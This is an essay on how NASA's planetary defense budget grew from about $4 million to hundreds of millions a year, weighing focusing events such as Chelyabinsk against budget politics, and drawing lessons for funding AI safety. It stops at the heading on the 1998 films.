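# How NASA's asteroid defense program won lasting funding without a disaster, and what AI safety can copy

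## The asteroid hazard and the cycle of panic and neglect

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, warning of impacts, and preparing to deflect the object or limit the damage. NASA is responsible for this work in the United States. Its spending on planetary defense rose from about $4 million a year in the 2000s to well over $100 million a year now, although no asteroid has killed large numbers of people in modern times.

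Governments more often pay for protection after a disaster than before one. The asteroid program interests people who work on AI safety, meaning research and oversight intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because they want lasting public funding before a disaster happens. It is not obvious that NASA got its money that way. The common assumptions that its asteroid budget rose steadily and that no event prompted the increase both need checking.

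### What can hit the Earth, and how often

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's orbit. The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) defines "close" as within 30 million miles. Nearly 50 tons of small fragments fall on the Earth every day, and most burn up. An object more than about 10 meters across may get through the atmosphere and do damage on the ground.

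Damage increases steeply with size, because an asteroid twice as wide has eight times the mass and so eight times the energy at the same speed. Fortunately, larger asteroids are rarer.

| Diameter | What an impact does | Rough interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | Explodes in the air; the shock wave breaks windows and damages buildings across a city | Several decades to a century |
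| About 140 m | Digs a crater a few kilometers wide and levels buildings 20 km away | About 20,000 years |
| About 1 km | Devastates an area the size of a country; dust may dim the Sun and ruin harvests worldwide | Several hundred thousand years |
| About 10 km | Causes a mass extinction, like the one that ended the dinosaurs | About 100 million years |

The intervals are order-of-magnitude estimates. Astronomers base them on how many objects of each size they think exist and how often those objects' orbits cross the Earth's path, and estimates for a single size can differ by a factor of two or more. Only the smallest size has a well-recorded modern case, an 18-meter object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. For the next size up, the NASA Office of Inspector General gives the example of 2020 LD, an asteroid that astronomers discovered after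 it had passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. They estimate that it is between 50 and 200 meters across, and an impact would have released about as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT.

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid impact decades ahead once they have found the object. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* notes that changing an asteroid's speed by a centimeter per second may be enough to make it miss. Over ten years, that change in speed alone adds up to about 3,000 km. A push along the direction of travel also slightly alters the length of the orbit, which brings the total shift to roughly three times as much, more than the Earth's radius of about 6,400 km. The same push achieves almost nothing with only a few months' notice, so planetary defense began as a search for asteroids.

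### From alarm to boredom

The literature on why governments lose interest in problems goes back to *Up and down with ecology*, an essay about pollution. In it, Downs (1972) argued that the American public seldom concentrates on any one domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and persists. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

At first, only experts worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event, or a series of them, brings "alarmed discovery" and a cheerful confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what the fix would require. Downs put more weight on sacrifice than on money, because many problems come from arrangements that some people enjoy, as smog comes from cars that millions of people like to drive. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the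 problem, and others get bored. By this time, a newer issue has usually appeared. After that, the problem gets little attention for a long time, though interest occasionally revives.

Writers on pandemics describe a similar pattern in funding, which they call panic and neglect. The phrase appears in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank set up after Ebola. An outbreak kills people and fills the news, and governments spend heavily on the response. Then news coverage fades, people forget, and preparedness loses out to needs that voters can see, until the next outbreak. Peter Sands, who chaired the group, added that even without forgetting, preparedness is hard to fund because nothing happens when it works. After ten years without an outbreak, a finance minister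 cannot easily tell whether the money prevented one or was never needed.

In 2019 another expert panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, also complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", according to CIDRAP's *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*. COVID-19 arrived within months. Five years later, the editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) still conceded that it is hard to justify spending on health threats that have not happened. *The Wild Side of Science* describes deep cuts to disease surveillance only a few years after the pandemic.

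Most accounts of the cycle of panic and neglect come from people arguing for more pandemic money, who have every reason to see neglect. The budget evidence is more mixed. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that the federal program for preparing hospitals shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018, and that preparedness funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell between 2011 and 2020. But over roughly the same years, the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, increased its spending on prevention. Some funding evidently continues after attention fades, and it would be useful to know which kinds do.

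### What an event can do

Political scientists call the shock that starts such a cycle a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces its later history. In Kingdon's account, statistics about a problem, which he called indicators, and reports on how existing programs are doing often fail to get officials' attention by themselves, so a problem needs a push. If the push comes when a solution is ready and the politics are favorable, a window opens for a while and advocates can get a policy adopted.

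Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition so that researchers could measure focusing events. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm to a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Because possible future harm counts, a comet that hits another planet or a near miss could qualify even if nobody dies. The requirement of a definable place fits asteroids less well, since an undiscovered asteroid might land anywhere.

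Birkland says "potential" because many disasters change nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will lead to change. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. But an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law or a budget. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings take up much of the agenda in the United States but seldom lead to new policy. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience has to accumulate over several events.

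Birkland and Downs disagree about what remains after public interest fades. Birkland thinks an event can cause permanent change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which outlasted public interest in the spill. But Downs was less pessimistic on this point than the people who now talk of panic and neglect. He wrote that the programs and offices founded during the surge of interest "almost always persist", though with less money than the problem needs. His example was the federal anti-poverty office, which Congress replaced with a successor agency three years after his article appeared.

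Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by coding 2,071 cases in which a US federal organization was created, closed or replaced between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity fell after the peak but stayed above its earlier level. In defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Peters and Hogwood avoided using budgets as a measure because budgets can change through inertia alone. Their result therefore shows that government stays active in a field once it has entered it, but not that funding lasts, since an office can survive for decades on very little money.

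A rival account describes stability rather than a cycle. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that a small set of people and institutions usually controls how government defines an issue and who gets to decide on it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that such "policy monopolies" keep a field stable for long periods, and that change comes when one of them breaks down.

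These accounts would look different on a budget chart, though none would show steady growth. Under panic and neglect, funding jumps and then falls back to where it started. If funding behaves like Peters and Hogwood's organizations, it falls only part of the way back. Under Baumgartner and Jones's account, we would expect funding to stay flat, shift suddenly to a new level, and then stay flat again.

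### Why asteroids ought to have lost

A rare and severe risk is likely to be neglected in this system, and large asteroid impacts are among the rarest risks. If a 140-meter object hits the Earth once in 20,000 years, the chance of an impact during a four-year presidential term is about 1 in 5,000, so a president who cancels the search will almost certainly never have reason to regret it. The United States covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface, so a small asteroid arriving at random will nearly always come down in the sea or in another country. Nobody alive remembers a large asteroid disaster, whereas pandemics return often enough to frighten each new generation of officials.

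Yet NASA has a legal mandate for asteroid defense, a permanent office and a space telescope under construction. These make asteroid defense look like an exception to the cycle of panic and neglect, though an imperfect one. In May 2025, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that a single full-time civil servant was overseeing the asteroid defense office.

Downs may explain part of the puzzle, because he did not think every problem goes through his cycle. He wrote that the ones that do generally share three traits: only a minority suffers from the problem, the suffering results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Asteroids have the first trait to an extreme degree, since nobody suffers from them in an ordinary year. They lack the other two. No industry profits from asteroids, the remedy is a telescope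 rather than a change in how people live, and an impact is extremely exciting as public problems go. By Downs's criteria, then, asteroids hardly reach the painful third stage of the cycle. This should worry anyone hoping to apply the lesson to AI, because powerful companies and many users benefit from the technology that carries the risk.

### How money reaches a program

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between promised and actual funding. Each year the White House sends Congress a spending request for each program, but only the appropriations that Congress then passes provide money. An authorization law can set goals and permit spending, but it doesn't fund them. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required NASA to find 90% of NEOs at least 140 meters across by 2020. In 2010 a National Research Council study found the funding grossly insufficient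 for the task, as The Space Review recounts, and NASA missed the deadline. A bill that passes only one chamber has no legal force. In 1994 the House voted to have NASA catalogue the kilometer-sized objects within ten years, but the bill never reached the president.

Budget timing also causes trouble. The fiscal year begins on October 1, and when Congress is late it usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds agencies near last year's level and generally forbids new projects. A program is easier to track through these delays if it has its own budget line, a separately named entry that others in the agency cannot quietly spend. Its money is also harder to divert. Budget requests take most of a year to prepare, so an increase announced weeks after a scare may already have been in the draft. An increase may also be temporary from the start. The request that followed Chelyabinsk raised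 spending on the asteroid search for a single year and projected a return to the old level from 2015.

### The dates, and what might explain them

- **1992:** NASA gives Congress *The Spaceguard Survey*, a report proposing an international search for dangerous NEOs.
- **July 1994:** Fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watch.
- **1998:** NASA begins the Spaceguard Survey, with the goal of finding 90% of NEOs at least 1 km across within ten years.
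- **December 2005:** The George E. Brown Act extends the goal to objects of 140 meters.
- **February 2013:** An asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk.
- **January 2016:** NASA creates the Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO).
- **September 2022:** NASA's DART spacecraft hits an asteroid and changes its orbit.
- **Late 2026:** The European spacecraft Hera is due at the same asteroid to examine the result.

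Alarming events are the obvious explanation for the funding, and two of them are on the list. But the 1992 report came two years before the comet struck Jupiter, so somebody was already pushing for action, and scientists and their allies in Congress may deserve the credit usually given to the comet. Another possible explanation is the 90% target, which lets Congress check progress every year and gives NASA a reason to ask for more money when it falls short. The deflection test may have helped by showing that the money could buy a defense as well as a warning. The program may also have been too cheap to be worth cutting. Some of the increases may have come because asteroids were useful to a larger NASA program for reasons other than defense. These explanations put the big increases in different years, so the budget record can rule some of them out.

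## How the budget grew, and what each increase was tied to

NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on the asteroid search from 1998, when the Spaceguard Survey began, until 2009. The George E. Brown Act, which Congress passed during that period, made the task far larger, but the budget didn't grow. Consumer prices rose by almost a fifth between 2002 and 2009, so a budget that stayed at $4 million lost about a sixth of its purchasing power.

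*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) is the most useful yearly record. It lists the White House request for each year next to the amount the program received. Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership organization that lobbies for space exploration. The figures from 2008 to 2019 come from this record, and the 2023 figure comes from a later count by Dreier. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

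| Fiscal year | Request | Actual | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | — | 3–5 a year | Search from the ground |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | Plus 1.9 from another research budget |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Includes 6.4 for DART |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | Includes 16.1 for DART |
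| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | Includes 41.0 for DART |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | Includes 98.0 for DART |
| 2023 | — | 137.8 | |
| 2026 | 266.3 | 300.0 | NEO Surveyor only |
| 2027 | 283.7 | Undecided | NEO Surveyor only |

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find asteroids. The ground-based search had a budget of $41 million in FY2025. If that budget has stayed near the same level, the whole program now costs about $340 million a year, or 1.4% of NASA's budget, up from 0.02% in FY2009.

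The budget grew unevenly. It stayed at about $4 million for twelve years, then at $20 million for two years and at $40 million for two more. It rose for three years and then doubled in one. NASA spent almost as much on planetary defense in FY2018 and FY2019 together ($233 million) as in the previous ten years ($252 million). But the budget never fell back to its starting level, as it would have in a cycle of panic and neglect. Baumgartner and Jones's account fits this pattern most closely, although these plateaus were short.

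Sources disagree about the FY2011 budget. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) puts the budget at $20 million a year from FY2011 to FY2013, but Dreier reports that NASA requested $20.8 million for FY2011 and received $7.8 million. Dreier is probably right, because Congress funded the government that year through continuing resolutions instead of a regular budget, which left little room for an increase. The Inspector General's report also puts total spending since 1998 at about $100 million. Dreier's figures add up to roughly that by the end of FY2013, while counting FY2011 at $20 million would bring the total closer to $115 million. By Dreier's account, the White House requested the first big increase in 2010 and NASA received it in FY2012.

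### What the 4,000% figure measures

Growth from $3.3 million in FY2008 to $137.8 million in FY2023 is a factor of 41.8, which is a rise of about 4,080%. So the headline claim is correct. (Dreier's 2019 article also mentions "4200% growth", which treats a factor of 42 as if it were the rise. The rise from FY2009 to FY2019 was about 4,140%.)

The growth is very large by all the measures below, but the percentage depends heavily on its starting year, FY2008, which was the lowest in the series. If we start from FY2009 instead, and count the extra $1.9 million that the auditors found in another research budget, spending grew about 25-fold by FY2023. Consumer prices also rose by a little over 40% between 2008 and 2023, so the original $3.3 million is worth about $4.7 million in 2023 money, which reduces the factor of 41.8 to about 29. Dreier's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset* adjusts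 for inflation with NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the agency's own costs, so its adjusted figures differ somewhat from these.

A more serious problem is that the percentage combines spacecraft development with the search budget. In FY2014 the program had no spacecraft of its own in development and spent $40.5 million. In FY2025 the search budget was $41 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The search budget pays for survey telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, the centers that collect sightings and calculate orbits, radar observations, and studies of how to deflect an asteroid. Prices rose by more than a third over those eleven years, so it bought about a quarter less in 2025 than in 2014. It was higher for a time in between. Dreier gives a figure of $59 million for everything except DART in FY2019.

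Nearly all the lasting growth since 2014 has therefore gone into spacecraft, first DART and then NEO Surveyor. Unlike search funding, spacecraft funding peaks while engineers are building the hardware and mostly disappears after launch. DART cost $98 million in FY2019, and NASA expected to need only $9 million for it by FY2022. To keep its total budget up, the program needs another mission ready each time one ends.

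### A search for places to send astronauts

Dreier notes that the case for finding dangerous asteroids was the same in 2010 as in 2005, and that Congress had already accepted it by passing the George E. Brown Act. He reasoned that the politics must have changed instead, so he looked for what else NASA was doing when its budget requests jumped.

He found the answer in human spaceflight. In 2009 the Obama administration appointed a committee to review Constellation, NASA's late and over-budget program to return astronauts to the Moon. The committee called the program unsustainable and suggested a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. A few months later, in its FY2011 budget request, the White House canceled Constellation and asked for five times as much money for the asteroid search. NASA told Congress that the asteroids it hoped to find might be "destinations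 and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010, Obama's national space policy directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

The connection was practical as well as rhetorical, because the telescopes used to search for hazardous asteroids also find ones that astronauts could visit. Astronauts can reach an asteroid only if its orbit brings it close to Earth at the right time and speed, so mission planners would have had few candidates to choose from without a larger catalog.

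The same thing happened in the FY2014 request, which doubled the search budget to about $40 million. That request introduced the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan for a robotic spacecraft to capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would visit it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it wrote in the request that the search would "support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid". Dreier thinks the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013 is unlikely to explain the increase, since the White House had already settled the FY2014 figure by then.

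In 2014, SpaceNews described the program as supporting a search for both hazardous asteroids and targets for the redirect mission. But the redirect mission needed an asteroid of no more than 1,000 tons, or roughly 10 meters across, while the law required NASA to look for objects of 140 meters or more. The NASA Office of Inspector General complained that year that managers could not explain how some of the projects they supported served the program's goals. Working for a richer program brought money to the search, but also work that had little to do with protecting people from asteroids.

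### Maryland and the money for DART

The next increase began in Congress. The White House requested $50 million for the asteroid program in both FY2017 and FY2018. Congress provided $60 million and then $76 million, including money each year for DART, the deflection test. NASA did not formally propose DART until its FY2019 request.

Dreier thinks the reason was probably jobs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed DART. In 2017 it was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that studies the Sun, and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow. Without DART, its engineers would soon have run short of work, and members of Congress from Maryland had good reason to care about that. Dreier infers this from the timing and the location, and cites no legislator who gave jobs as a reason.

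His own table, however, lists $6.4 million for DART in FY2016, a year when Congress provided exactly what the White House had requested. NASA was evidently paying for early work already, so Congress gave more money, sooner, to a project that already existed. A mission that already has a team and a budget is harder for an agency to drop. Some of DART's money also seems to have come from the asteroid search. Between FY2017 and FY2018, DART's funding rose by $25 million while the total rose by only $16 million, which left $9 million less for everything else.

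### The separate budget line

The White House tripled its request for planetary defense to $150 million in FY2019. The asteroid search had been a small part of the Research and Analysis account, which mainly pays for scientists' grants. In FY2018 NASA renamed the program Planetary Defense and gave it its own budget line, at the level of Mars Exploration and of Discovery, a long-running series of competitively chosen planetary missions. The new line could also fund a series of spacecraft, starting with DART.

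The separate budget line made the biggest difference to NEO Surveyor, because planetary defense no longer had to win a science competition to get a spacecraft. The mission had competed for years under earlier names for a place in the Discovery program and never won one. Reviewers wanted missions that would answer scientific questions, and a telescope that mainly counts hazards does not look impressive by that standard. Dreier makes this point, and a 2019 National Academies study cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General also found that planetary defense was at a disadvantage when it competed with exploration for money. The Inspector General also describes a report on the planetary defense office's problems that NASA's policy staff drafted in 2023. NASA never released it because the staff expected resistance from the science directorate and the agency's leaders.

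NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, not in 2019 along with this budget line, as some accounts say. The office had no line of its own for roughly its first two years. *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, by the NASA Office of Inspector General, explains that officials used the inspector general's critical 2014 audit to justify setting up the coordination office. The auditors had found one program executive, with no staff, managing 64 grants, contracts and other awards.

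A separate budget line did not stop NASA from openly proposing a cut. In 2022 NASA proposed taking $130 million from NEO Surveyor, and the National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA's NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* records the society's joint appeal to Congress with the Planetary Society. By then NASA's astronauts were preparing for the Moon and had no need for asteroids. Under Dreier's argument, we would expect the program to suffer at such a time, so the proposed cut supports his argument and weakens the idea that the budget line had made the gains safe.

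In the 2023 slides for The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, Dreier summarized his view as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The slides pair the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 with a House request for a survey, and the close approach of the asteroid Apophis in 2004 with the law of 2005. After both events, the annual budget was still about $4 million. The slides credit most of the growth to NASA's own requests, and the yearly figures support this. Congress matched the request exactly every year from FY2012 to FY2016, and the doubling in FY2014 and the tripling in FY2019 both started with the White House.

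### How well the argument holds up

Dreier works for an organization that wants more planetary missions and spends much of its time lobbying Congress, so he has an interest in arguing that political skill decides budgets. However, he gives his own organization no credit for the big increases, and the auditors, who have no such interest, report the same jumps from $4 million to $20 million to $40 million. The disagreement is only about what caused the increases.

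The NASA Office of Inspector General instead writes that NASA scaled up the search in response to the 2005 mandate. The mandate alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because the White House sent Congress four more requests of about $4 million after it became law. But the mandate also led to the 2010 National Research Council report on the asteroid hazard, which is a strong alternative to the astronaut plan as an explanation. NASA cited the report in its FY2011 request. The council published an interim version in 2009 and the final one in early 2010, in the same months as the new plan for human spaceflight. Dreier accepts that the report laid the groundwork for the increase. Either the report or the astronaut plan might have been enough, and we can't separate their effects using the budget record.

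The FY2014 increase is better evidence for Dreier, since it closely followed the Asteroid Redirect Mission rather than a new council report. Some doubt remains, because agencies routinely connect whatever they want to the president's favorite project. NASA's sentence about retrieving an asteroid shows that its managers expected the connection to help, but not that the White House would have refused the money without it.

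More cases would strengthen my reading, which is based on three budget increases at one agency. Two coincided with astronaut plans and one with a laboratory's need for work.

The argument also explains the early growth better than what followed. Planetary defense funding was at its highest in FY2026, when NASA had no plans to send astronauts to an asteroid.

The 2005 mandate better explains the recent money. NEO Surveyor is meant to finish the search that the law requires. In a 2022 law, Congress told NASA to prioritize the telescope and to report every year until it reaches the 90% goal. The latest edition of the National Academies' ten-year plan for planetary science, which carries great weight inside NASA, was also the first to endorse planetary defense. The most likely explanation combines the two causes. Kingdon thought advocates need a plan ready when a window opens. The mandate and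 the council's report meant that one was ready, and the astronaut program opened the window. If so, the money's timing depended mostly on alignment with the astronaut program, and the mandate determined what NASA would eventually have to build with it.

### Why the money outlived the Asteroid Redirect Mission

In 2017 the White House proposed to cancel the Asteroid Redirect Mission, and NASA wound it down. If the search had depended entirely on that mission, it should have lost the $20 million it gained in 2014. But spending on everything except DART fell by only about $9 million, from $43.9 million in FY2017 to $35 million in FY2018, and rose again the next year.

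The timing helped the program keep its funding. When the redirect mission ended, NASA was already paying for DART and Congress was adding to that money, so the program had new backers before it lost the old ones. A cut would also have forced NASA to end or shrink some of the search's awards. Auditors counted 64 of these in FY2013, more than half of them worth over $100,000 each. The 140-meter goal was still law and far from being met. Budget officials also usually start from last year's figure, so it is easier to keep a program at $40 million than to raise it to that level.

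Nobody has shown which of these mattered most. The pattern resembles the partial decline that Peters and Hogwood found in government organizations.

### Two attempts to cut NASA science

In its FY2026 and FY2027 requests, the White House proposed to cut NASA's science budget by almost half, which put the program under much more pressure. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* and Kiraly's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026).

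| | FY2026 request | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA science | 3,905 | 7,250 | 3,894 | 6,000 |
| Planetary science | 1,892 | 2,541 | 1,876 | 2,500 |
| NEO Surveyor | 266 | 300 | 284 | 284 |
| OSIRIS-APEX | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Congress rejected the FY2026 cuts. The House had supported $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor and the Senate $300 million, and Congress adopted the Senate figure, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. The president signed the spending law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

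Ten weeks later the White House tried again to cut NASA's budget. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the proposal would cut science by 46% and probably end 53 missions. The White House named only a handful of these missions. The rest were missing from the budget tables, and Planetary Society staff had to identify them by comparing the proposal with the previous year's. NEO Surveyor would lose only 5% of its funding, while planetary science as a whole would lose 26%.

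The decision to keep NEO Surveyor in the request is weak evidence of how much the White House values protection from asteroids. The White House also kept two missions unrelated to defense: Dragonfly, which will go to Saturn's moon Titan, and the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which will study distant galaxies and planets around other stars. As Dreier points out, all three are close to launch, and canceling a nearly finished spacecraft wastes most of the money spent on it.

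OSIRIS-APEX is a useful comparison, because it also concerns a dangerous kind of asteroid and the White House tried to end it twice. The spacecraft, then called OSIRIS-REx, collected material from the asteroid Bennu and returned it to Earth in 2023. NASA then sent it on toward Apophis, which is about 340 meters across and will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029, close enough to see with the naked eye. OSIRIS-APEX could meet Apophis that June and study how the Earth's gravity had changed it. If the visit were canceled, NASA could not simply reschedule it. The mission costs about $20 million a year, a fifteenth of what NEO Surveyor received in FY2026.

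The Planetary Defense Coordination Office neither pays for OSIRIS-APEX nor manages it, so the separate budget line did not protect the mission. The spacecraft was also vulnerable because it had finished its original job and was still working, like nearly half of the 53 missions on Dreier's list. Congress saved the mission in FY2026. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that on May 13, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved another $20 million for it, along with at least $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. The committee matched the White House figure for the telescope but added more than $2 billion to the White House figure for science.

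The Senate committee released its bill on November 12. It would give NASA science $7.43 billion, slightly more than in FY2026, and it explicitly rejects all 53 terminations, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). OSIRIS-APEX should therefore continue if the Senate's bill becomes law. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a final funding law for FY2027. A stopgap law was funding the government until December 11, and the Planetary Society expected the new Congress to make the decision after taking office in January.

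Under a stopgap law, the White House might try to hold NASA to its own lower figures. Kiraly argues that the House committee's vote makes this difficult because, once a committee has acted, the White House budget office's own rules tie stopgap spending to the lower of the House and Senate figures. Congress has also written minimum amounts for particular missions into its bills, so that NASA cannot move the money elsewhere. These protections came too late for many of NASA's staff. More than 4,000 civil servants left in 2025, while the agency was preparing for cuts that Congress later rejected.

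NASA also reorganized itself in 2026, merging some of its main divisions and changing its budget structure. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reports that the senators kept the old structure in their bill because the changes came too late and with too little detail. It is not yet clear how the reorganization will affect the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The danger is that a new structure could fold planetary defense back into a larger science account, where it would again have to compete with missions to planets and moons.

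Planetary defense funding will face a harder test when NEO Surveyor is finished. NASA projections cited by its Office of Inspector General show the funding falling sharply after FY2027, and as of 2025 the agency had no further mission planned to find or deflect asteroids. Without one, most of the remaining program will be the ground-based search, funded at about the same dollar amount as in 2014.

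## Near misses and distant impacts: what they changed

We can test the claim that no event drove the asteroid program by going through the alarming events in order and checking what Congress, NASA and the United Nations did in the two years or so after each.

| Event | What followed | Yearly money for the search |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989: the asteroid Asclepius passes the Earth | A House committee asks for a study (1990) | No regular program |
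| July 1994: Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | The House votes for a catalog of 1 km objects (1994); NASA does a second study (1995) | No regular program |
| 1998: two films about impacts, and a false alarm | NASA adopts the goal of finding 90% in ten years | $3–5 million, flat until 2009 |
| December 2004: the Apophis alarm | The George E. Brown Act (December 2005) | About $4 million before and after |
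| February 2013: the Chelyabinsk explosion | A UN committee endorses two international groups (2013) | $20.5 million, then $40.5 million in FY2014 |
| Early 2025: the 2024 YR4 alarm | First real use of the warning procedure; a House hearing | No clear effect |

Money rose within two years of only one of these events, Chelyabinsk, and writers disagree about why.

### From a near miss to a report

The asteroid Asclepius passed within 400,000 miles of the Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers then thought it was between a fifth and half a mile wide. In 1990 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a society of aerospace engineers, published a paper on the asteroid threat, which The Space Review credits with prompting Congress to act. That September a House committee wrote that astronomers had to find asteroids much faster. So even this first request depended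 on engineers using the near miss to make a proposal.

Morrison (1992), an astronomer at NASA's Ames Research Center, compiled the agency's answer, *The Spaceguard Survey*. The House science committee held the first congressional hearing on the subject in March 1993. Morrison (2002) later told the same committee, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, that there had been very little support outside it at the time. The near miss had led to a plan and interested a few legislators, but it had not led to a survey.

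### Four years from the comet to the survey

Jupiter's gravity had torn the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 into 21 pieces, some of them two kilometers across. When they struck the planet in July 1994, they released far more energy than all the nuclear weapons on Earth could. Nobody had watched two bodies in the solar system collide before.

Morrison recalled in a note published by SpaceRef that the ten-year deadline came from a request Congress made during the week of the impacts. The bill that the House passed later that year told NASA to catalog every comet and asteroid over 1 km that crosses the Earth's orbit, "to the extent practicable". It also required a plan by February 1995, with a budget for each of the following five years.

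That bill never became law, but NASA set up a second committee anyway, led by Gene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers. It reported in 1995, and by Morrison's account NASA effectively rejected its recommendations. But according to a hearing summary reprinted in *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*, NASA's Carl Pilcher told a House committee that the agency was following all of the Shoemaker committee's advice except for a new two-meter telescope, because upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job. Both accounts may be fair, since a new telescope was probably the most expensive recommendation.

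In early 1997 Shoemaker asked Congress for more money. The House backed a faster search in another NASA bill and asked the agency for a cost estimate. In 1998, four years after the comet hit Jupiter, NASA announced its goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across.

It is unclear whether Congress ordered this survey. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) calls it a congressional mandate, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* also says Congress directed it. The Space Review describes only House bills, followed by a goal that NASA announced itself. If that account is complete, the most spectacular event in the program's history did not produce a law, and the first legally binding survey target was the one set in 2005.

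The comet won a House majority for a survey proposal that was already two years old, and attached a deadline to it. This is close to Kingdon's account of how a policy window opens. The Space Review argues that without the comet, policy would have advanced "far more slowly, if at all". NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that the agency set up its search program in the wake of the collision.

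### Why an impact on Jupiter could stand in for a disaster

The comet's collision with Jupiter barely changed estimates of the Earth's risk. Jupiter is more than 300 times as massive as the Earth and attracts far more comets, so an impact there is poor evidence of how soon one will happen here. But the collision made it possible for people outside astronomy to take the danger seriously. They had associated large impacts with the dinosaurs, and now astronomers around the world had watched one happen.

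The effects were also easy to grasp. In *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects*, Schmitt, Carolyn Shoemaker, David Levy and colleagues (2003) wrote that the dust cloud on Jupiter grew larger than the Earth and that a similar impact here would have destroyed civilization. They called the comet "a shot across our bow". Shoemaker and Levy had helped discover it.

Astronomers had found the comet sixteen months before it struck, which gave observatories and journalists time to prepare. After an earthquake or a flood, relief takes much of the money and attention. These impacts left no victims to help and nothing to rebuild, so the obvious thing to discuss was how to prevent the next impact. The drawback was that no group of survivors kept pressing Congress once the pictures were no longer news.

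An event that nobody sees has little chance of having this effect, even when it happens much closer to Earth. In June 2002 an asteroid about 100 yards across passed within 75,000 miles of Earth, and astronomers found it three days later. SpaceNews describes a more recent fireball that exploded above thick cloud, which researchers later found in satellite images. Both events were better evidence of the danger to Earth than a comet hitting Jupiter, but the public couldn't watch either of them.

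### The films of 1998

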